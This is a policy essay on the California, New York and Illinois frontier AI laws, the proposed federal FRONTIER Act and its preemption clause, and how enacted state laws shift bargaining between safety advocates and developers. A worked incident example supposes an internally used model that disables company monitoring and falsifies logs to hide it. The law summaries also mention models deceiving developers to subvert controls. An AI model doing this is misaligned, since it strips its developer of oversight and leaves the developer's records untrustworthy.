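# State frontier AI laws as bargaining leverage for a federal transparency law

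## The proposed exchange and the parties to it

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) each enacted a law on the few companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Congress has passed no comparable law. Several members have proposed one, but their proposals would generally also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

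The condition raises a question for safety advocates, the groups and individuals who seek rules against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Do the enacted state laws give them leverage to win a better federal law than they would otherwise get? A side has leverage when it can get better terms because it can tolerate having no deal, or because the other side would suffer without one. If the state laws do provide leverage, advocates also have to decide whether to use it in the current negotiation or wait.

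### What would change hands

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two released in June 2026. The bill covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning toward the total (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The usual examples are the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists those five firms among the ones the June draft would have covered.

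Like the state laws, the bill is mainly a transparency law. It requires companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents, but mostly lets them decide what level of safety to meet.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the trade as it stood in July. Large developers would publish and comply with a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit, and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The very largest would also have to admit licensed outside verifiers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The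 summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

Developers would accept a federal regulator and receive one set of rules. Safety advocates would receive nationwide duties and a federal enforcer, but would give up the three state laws and the chance of a stricter fourth. Losing that chance may be the bigger loss, because federal duties would replace much of what the three laws provide, while nothing in the July text replaces a state's power to go further. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the penalties, so states would keep some enforcement power but lose the power to write the rules.

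Exchanging preemption of state law for federal rules has a long history. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that it does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. The reasons are legal as well as political. As they read the Supreme Court's decisions, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved.

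State legislation can push Congress to act without producing strong federal rules. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers who feared a patchwork of state labeling bills lobbied for preemption, and Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. But less than a month after Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute this partly to the weakness of Vermont's case, since experts broadly agreed that the foods posed no additional risk.

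Republicans in Congress have also tried preemption with nothing in exchange. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years without supplying a federal rule, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. None of the three frontier laws existed yet, so they can't explain that result. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* points to a backlash from state attorneys general, consumer groups and lawmakers of both parties. House Republicans then tried to put the moratorium into the annual defense bill, and failed again. Preemption with nothing in exchange therefore already faced strong resistance, and any leverage from the state laws adds to it.

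### Preemption and its forms

Congress can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," even when state law conflicts with it. Congress still needs authority over the subject, which here would come from its power to regulate interstate commerce. That is why the FRONTIER Act's definitions repeatedly refer to models and companies in "interstate or foreign commerce."

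Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide preemption into express and implied in *Federal Preemption*, a primer written for Congress. In express preemption, the federal statute contains a clause displacing state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, forbids states to make rules on airline "rates, routes, or services." In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement from the structure and purpose of the federal law. Courts have found implied preemption where federal regulation occupies a whole field, as with nuclear safety, and where state and federal law conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

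A statute can preempt state law both expressly and by implication. Adkins and colleagues cite a Supreme Court case on car safety in which the preemption clause did not reach the state claims, but the Court held them preempted by implication. A narrow clause therefore does not guarantee that state laws outside it survive. Drafters try to address this with savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law Congress means to leave alone, but their effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

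How much authority states lose under a preemption clause depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from adding to the federal rules on a subject, even with stricter ones. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the example of the federal cigarette labeling act, which bars states from requiring their own health warnings on packets. Floor preemption displaces only state rules that are weaker than the federal ones. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones, and states have done so.

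Section 9 of the July bill sets a ceiling on state law in the areas it covers. In November Trahan published an outline that turns it into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she has not released the full text. Under a floor, safety advocates would give up very little, and developers would gain correspondingly little, because SB 53 or any successor would survive wherever it protected people better than the federal law. Presumably a court would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

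Developers want to be rid of a patchwork, a set of state laws that differ enough that complying with one does not ensure compliance with the others. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, listed preventing a patchwork as a purpose of the bill. Carmakers expected a patchwork in the 1960s, when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own emissions limits after California had set the first. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry learned that it could live with two standards but not more. In September 2025, they did not think AI developers were in that position yet, because most state AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as sexual imagery or political advertising, and hardly any dealt with how companies build models.

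### The parties

Safety advocates disagree about preemption. Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the July bill in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he would like to see some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it was a step in the right direction but left important issues open. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted Congress to make sure that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. These reactions are not a survey of the field, since a sponsor's press release selects for praise, but they do show that some serious advocates would accept preemption if they got enough in return.

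Consumer, labor and privacy groups overlap with this camp, but they worry about much more than catastrophic risk. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among those that challenged the preemption clause in the June draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025.

Large developers generally want a single set of rules and would accept disclosure requirements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already have support from both the big developers and safety advocates. This is a politician's account of what companies will accept, and it doesn't commit them to any particular text. But two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Information Technology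 Industry Council, backed the June draft.

Other parts of the industry want preemption with the lightest possible federal rules. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) have lobbied for this. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those totals include AI legislation of every kind, so they are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers in particular. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that is much closer to what this group wants than the FRONTIER Act is. It would shield developers from lawsuits and create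 no new rulemaking agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the tech industry praised it.

State legislators stand to lose authority in a deal that other people negotiate. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a state may legislate partly to get its own rules in place before federal rules arrive. Legislators from both parties oppose preemption. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act. One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. His bill on frontier developers had failed that year after the White House wrote to the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

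The partnership behind the FRONTIER Act is under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats never united behind the June draft either. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

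President Trump has repeatedly called for preemption. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes his November 2025 statement that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." His executive order the following month directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, as EPIC's director Alan Butler argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump needs Congress to pass a statute to override state laws broadly.

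### What a federal bill needs to pass

Congress usually needs the President's agreement too. A bill has to pass both houses in identical form, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate first. Budget reconciliation bills, such as the one that contained the 2025 moratorium, are exempt from the 60-vote requirement. Once both houses pass a bill, it goes to the President. If he vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again.

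A recent bill on energy permits shows the ordinary route through Congress. According to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), senators voted on November 9 to cut off debate and passed the bill ten days later, 62 to 33. The House then passed the Senate's version without changes, 249 to 176, and sent it to Trump. House Democrats had faced much the same choice that safety advocates face now. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted his party to hold out for better terms because it would control both chambers from January, but 46 Democrats voted for the bill.

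Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. With everyone voting, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to end debate. Democrats can block a preemption bill they dislike, but until January 2029 they cannot enact one of their own without either Trump's consent or substantial Republican defections. That is a problem for a federal floor, since it would preserve much of the state-by-state variation Trump objects to. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

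### Chronology

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted to strip the ten-year moratorium. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The midterm elections took place on November 3, 2026, and Trahan published her revised outline on November 19.

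## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Most of the wording in the three laws comes from California's. New York adopted that wording in place of a stricter text its legislature had already passed. Illinois later followed California's law and added a requirement for an outside audit.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, the year before. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that SB 1047 originally prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 lets developers decide whether to release a model and focuses on disclosure.

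GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and uses the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded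 the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover biased hiring software or job losses.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The ten subjects also include the risk from models used only internally, such as the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

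The major developers already published frameworks like this voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings. The more important change is that a large developer now breaks state law if it departs from its own framework.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in the model cards, or technical documents, that they already publish for new models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every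 three months.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a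 catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The public will not see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary once a year.

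SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Developers may not stop covered employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

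Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the disclosure and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this clause.

Federal rules can count as compliance with one part of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it later fails to meet the federal rule, it violates the California act. This option is limited to incident reporting. A developer would still owe California a framework and transparency reports, however good the federal equivalents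 were, unless Congress preempted those duties. (In practice one document might satisfy both governments.)

SB 53 preempts any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. The state legislature apparently wanted a single set of rules within California.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to Gluck, it defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before releasing a model, the company had to adopt and publish a written safety and security protocol and send a copy to two state agencies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the company had to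 keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them.

Two other duties went well beyond disclosure. A large developer had to implement appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention. A company could have followed its published protocol in full and still have violated these two provisions. The deployment bar looks closer to a negligence rule than to "strict liability," as Gluck labels it, since a company could presumably defend itself by showing that the risk was reasonable.

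In her signing memorandum, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the June text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that adopted much of SB 53 but kept several of New York's own provisions.

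Under New York's standard procedure for a deal like this, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, S. 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, repeals the June text and replaces it. The drafters followed California's law closely. For example, New York's legislative findings now also list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

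The amended law omits the June text's deployment bar and its requirements to have appropriate safeguards, keep replicable test records, and make named senior staff responsible for compliance. The June text covered some smaller models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The amended law has no separate provision for them.

New York also gave up a broader definition of a reportable incident. The June text would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of their controls, unauthorized use of a model, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt first. New York now uses California's definition, so the theft of weights is reportable only once someone has died or been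 injured. This may be as great a loss as the deployment bar for a regulator that wants early warning.

The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had set them at $10 million and $30 million, and Gluck's analysis of the June text found its penalties higher than California's.

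In some respects the California text was stronger than New York's June version. Adopting it added transparency reports and coverage of internal use, lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50, and removed language that limited a developer's responsibility when another person had inflicted the harm. Defining large developers by revenue instead of spending widens coverage in some cases and narrows it in others. A startup that spends $150 million on training but sells almost nothing would have been a large developer under the June text but is not under the amended one.

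After the signing, Gluck published a second comparison under the same title and found the two states' framework requirements largely identical. New York asks a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" each one. Gluck doubts that the choice of verb matters in practice.

The remaining differences are mostly administrative. New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. Reports go to a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office covering their owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. They also share the office's running costs.

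A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This paperwork requirement is the only bar on deployment left in the act. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessments.

The office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. California has nothing equivalent. Its Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, though, and it exempts universities doing academic research. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

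### Illinois's audit

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act takes many of its core duties from the California and New York laws. Its revenue threshold for large developers is the same $500 million. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the act applies if a developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois. A company therefore cannot avoid it by having its offices elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act also protects whistleblowers, as California's law does but New York's does not.

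Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The Illinois law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

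A year earlier, New York legislators had also considered requiring an annual audit, in the version of the RAISE Act with the $10 million penalties. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, and the company would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

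Illinois's act takes effect in stages. The whistleblower duties and a requirement to disclose information to the state begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties. No auditor will have examined a developer under the act before then, so Congress could preempt the audit requirement before anyone has seen how it works.

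Once the last Illinois duties begin, a large frontier developer will face these rules in the three states:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
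| Safety framework | Publish, comply, review yearly | Publish, comply, review yearly | Publish, implement, update yearly |
| Transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, according to coverage before signing |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency, according to coverage before signing |
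| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Separate maximum for later violations |
| Bar on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | No | No; in the June 2025 text only | Not among the duties in the official summary |

### One incident in three states

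Suppose a developer that earned $600 million in 2026 has trained a frontier model. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find that a model in internal use has switched off part of the company's monitoring and falsified the logs to hide this. Nobody was testing for such behavior, and it has caused no harm to anyone. The company's lawyers conclude that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident.

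The engineers' findings already support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company must report to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. Illinois probably has the same deadline. Tech Jacks Solutions, writing before Pritzker signed the act, cited reports that developers would have 72 hours to notify the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The California report must reach the state's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday, March 16.

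The required contents of an incident report are nearly the same in all three states. California and New York both require the company to report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company would presumably write one report to meet the 72-hour deadline and send it to all three states at once, so for a single incident the extra burden of having three laws is sending the report to two more states.

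The deadlines could matter more if the company were slow to decide whether an incident had occurred. If it spent a week investigating and confirmed the incident only on March 8, it might argue that it "discovered" the incident that day, which would move California's deadline to March 23. That argument would not help in New York, where knowing the relevant facts is enough to start the reporting period.

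If the model's behavior put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours under both the California and New York laws to alert the appropriate authority for the incident. One call to the right agency could satisfy both laws.

A federal reporting rule could simplify this without preempting state law if both states designated it as equivalent. The company would then file once with the federal government. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) would still require the company to send New York a copy at the same time, but California would not require one.

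If the company reported nothing, California could seek up to $1 million and New York up to another $1 million for a first violation. Together, the maximum penalties would equal about a third of one percent of its annual revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue would have to file the same reports with California and New York but would face neither penalty. If the same thing had happened in December 2026, only California's law would have been in force.

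### What alignment cost

The text that California and New York now share requires a large developer to say what it will do about catastrophic risk and then do it. The company chooses the capability thresholds, tests and mitigations, and neither law sets a minimum for any of them. For example, one of the ten subjects a developer must address is its use of outside assessors, and a company that wrote that it seldom uses them would arguably have described its approach.

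A developer can also weaken its own framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of making the change. Publicity restrains this somewhat, because journalists, investors and legislators can compare the two versions. The laws also give developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, since there are more ways to violate a detailed and demanding one.

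Illinois's audit addresses only part of this problem. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary, the auditor verifies that a developer complies with its own safety framework. An audit can therefore expose a company that ignores its commitments, but it is much less useful when a company follows a weak framework.

The two duties that New York dropped would have given the attorney general a case against such a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made this point while the June text awaited signature. It is hard to tell how much the duties would have achieved. The June text did not further define "unreasonable risk", so Hochul's complaint about specificity had some basis, and a court might not have settled the term's meaning until after a disaster. Still, a company preparing a release would have had to consider whether the model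 was safe enough to defend in court, whereas under the amended law it has to consider only whether it has followed its own framework.

Other states are moving toward the California model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

New York may return to a stricter standard. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who had introduced the amending bill, proposed that the office in the Department of Financial Services set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) gives the aim as preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," which is close to the standard New York had just repealed. The bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would probably bar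 New York from enacting it.

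## How an enacted state law changes each side's bargaining position

Developers have a reason to make concessions in exchange for a federal law that would stop bills like Gounardes's. How much they will concede and what advocates will accept depend on what each side expects to happen if Congress passes nothing.

### No-deal outcomes

A party's no-deal outcome is what it is left with if negotiations fail. Its usual name, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" or BATNA, comes from *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, according to Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Someone with a job offer at $90,000 has little reason to take the same work elsewhere for $80,000, and a second employer who knows about the first offer will have to beat it.

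Sebenius states in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that an agreement requires, at minimum, that each side prefer the deal to its own no-deal outcome. A party can therefore gain leverage by improving its own no-deal outcome or worsening the other side's.

A state law on frontier models strengthens advocates' bargaining position and weakens developers' because it stays in force if talks in Congress collapse. In California, developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents, so advocates would keep those disclosures without a federal law.

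Each side's no-deal outcome also depends on what the other side does next. Sebenius criticizes the common description of a BATNA as an outside option independent of the other party. If the FRONTIER Act fails, developers can lobby state legislatures, fund candidates and sue, while advocates can campaign for a fourth state law. *How No Deal Options Can Drive Great Deals* therefore gives the other side's alternative as much weight as one's own, and considers whether that alternative is getting better or worse.

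Developers' bargaining position seems to be getting worse at the moment. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, written after the midterms, predicts that Congress will become far less likely to preempt state laws, which will continue to set the baseline for compliance.

### Enacted laws and pending bills

A bill that has not passed can also worry developers, but it gives advocates much less to bargain with. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explains much of the difference by separating two kinds of threat. In the first, the speaker only tells the other side what they already intend to do. In the second, the speaker threatens an act that would hurt them too, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour, and nobody believes the threat unless the speaker has somehow become committed to carrying it out.

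A pending state bill is usually a threat that its sponsors want to carry out but may not be able to.

Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Developers have not had to comply with its requirements in the meantime.

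Once a bill becomes law, its opponents need a majority or a court ruling to undo it. Schelling describes moving into a position that the other side can end only by an overt and damaging act. He also points out that a party that prefers the status quo can keep it by being unavailable to negotiate. Before September 2025, developers could do this, because without negotiations they had no frontier law to obey. Now advocates can do it too, at least while the state laws survive.

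Advocates also cannot trade the state laws away by themselves. Encode AI, for example, can endorse a federal bill but cannot repeal SB 53. Schelling argued that such weakness can help a negotiator, because it is pointless to press someone for a concession they cannot make.

A state can still delay or replace a law after enacting it, however. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. The legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, before the original duties took effect and while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reported.

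Opponents can probably weaken a law most easily after it is signed but before it takes effect, when no company has yet built its procedures around it. New York's law does not take effect until January, and Illinois's audit requirement does not take effect until 2028.

### A worked example

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the standard formal treatment of how two parties divide the gains from a deal. It measures each side's gain relative to its no-deal outcome, which it assigns the value zero. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) restates the model with that outcome as a separate "status quo" point, which is more convenient here because state laws change the status quo.

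Nash derives from a few assumptions about fairness and rationality that the two parties will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over their no-deal outcomes. If they can also transfer something they both value equally, such as money, each side gains the same amount.

The numbers that follow are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. Suppose a federal law is worth 12 points in total to advocates and industry together. Its terms decide who gets the points. A tougher audit moves some from industry to advocates, and broader preemption moves some back. Let *A* be what advocates have with no deal and *I* what industry has. The deal then creates a gain of 12 − *A* − *I*, and with an equal split:

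- advocates end up with *A* + (12 − *A* − *I*)/2, which simplifies to 6 + (*A* − *I*)/2;
- industry ends up with 6 + (*I* − *A*)/2.

| Invented example | No deal: advocates | No deal: industry | Gain to divide | Deal: advocates | Deal: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state laws | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Clashing state laws | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Matching state laws | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

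With no state laws, industry is nearly as well off without a deal as with one, so it will concede very little. Advocates get 1 point and should take it, because they would otherwise get nothing.

In this example, clashing state laws raise the advocates' share from 1 to 6. Most of that gain, three points, comes from the trouble the laws cause developers. The other two points come from the protections advocates would keep if talks failed.

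When the laws converge, industry's no-deal outcome improves from 4 to 7. A company that can send one document to every state already has some of the uniformity it wanted from Congress, so it will concede less to get the rest. The advocates' share falls to 4.5. They lose 1.5 of the 5 points they gained from enactment but are still far better off than with no state laws.

Convergence also shrinks the gain to be divided from 4 points to 1, so each side gains only half a point by reaching a deal. A dispute over drafting or a concession to a third group could easily erase that gain for one side and make it better off walking away. Matching laws therefore make a deal less likely as well as less generous. This should worry advocates less than it might seem, because they lose very little if the deal falls through.

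The same arithmetic applies to pending bills. Nash treats an uncertain prospect as the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. Suppose there are no state laws yet, but pending bills have a one-in-four chance of creating the clashing situation. The advocates' no-deal outcome is then worth 1 and industry's 8.5, and a deal would give advocates 2.25. If the bills passed, a deal would give them 6. Pending bills therefore have some value as a threat, but less than a third of the improvement comes before enactment.

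The actual laws moved almost directly from the first row of the table to the third. New York's stricter June 2025 text would have caused the clash, but it never took effect. The remaining burden is mostly the small one of sending the same report to several offices.

The last two rows also simplify by holding the advocates' no-deal outcome at 4. New York gave up real protections to match California. If that lowered the advocates' no-deal outcome by one point, a deal would be worth 4 to them instead of 4.5. Illinois's audit has the opposite effect, since it adds both protection and cost. Copying may also help laws spread, because a legislator in a fourth state can point to three others that have adopted the same text. More coverage would raise *A* while uniformity raises *I*, and the model can't show which effect is larger.

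### What industry is buying

Matching state laws reduce what industry would concede for federal preemption only if industry wants uniformity. Matt Schruers, the chief executive of the trade group CCIA, more or less said that it does at a panel in Washington on December 1. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. According to Keith, he said the real question was whether the country had a harmonized national approach.

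Schruers worried that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they could use to do it, and that states might define AI products differently. He thought smaller businesses would bear especially heavy costs and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult.

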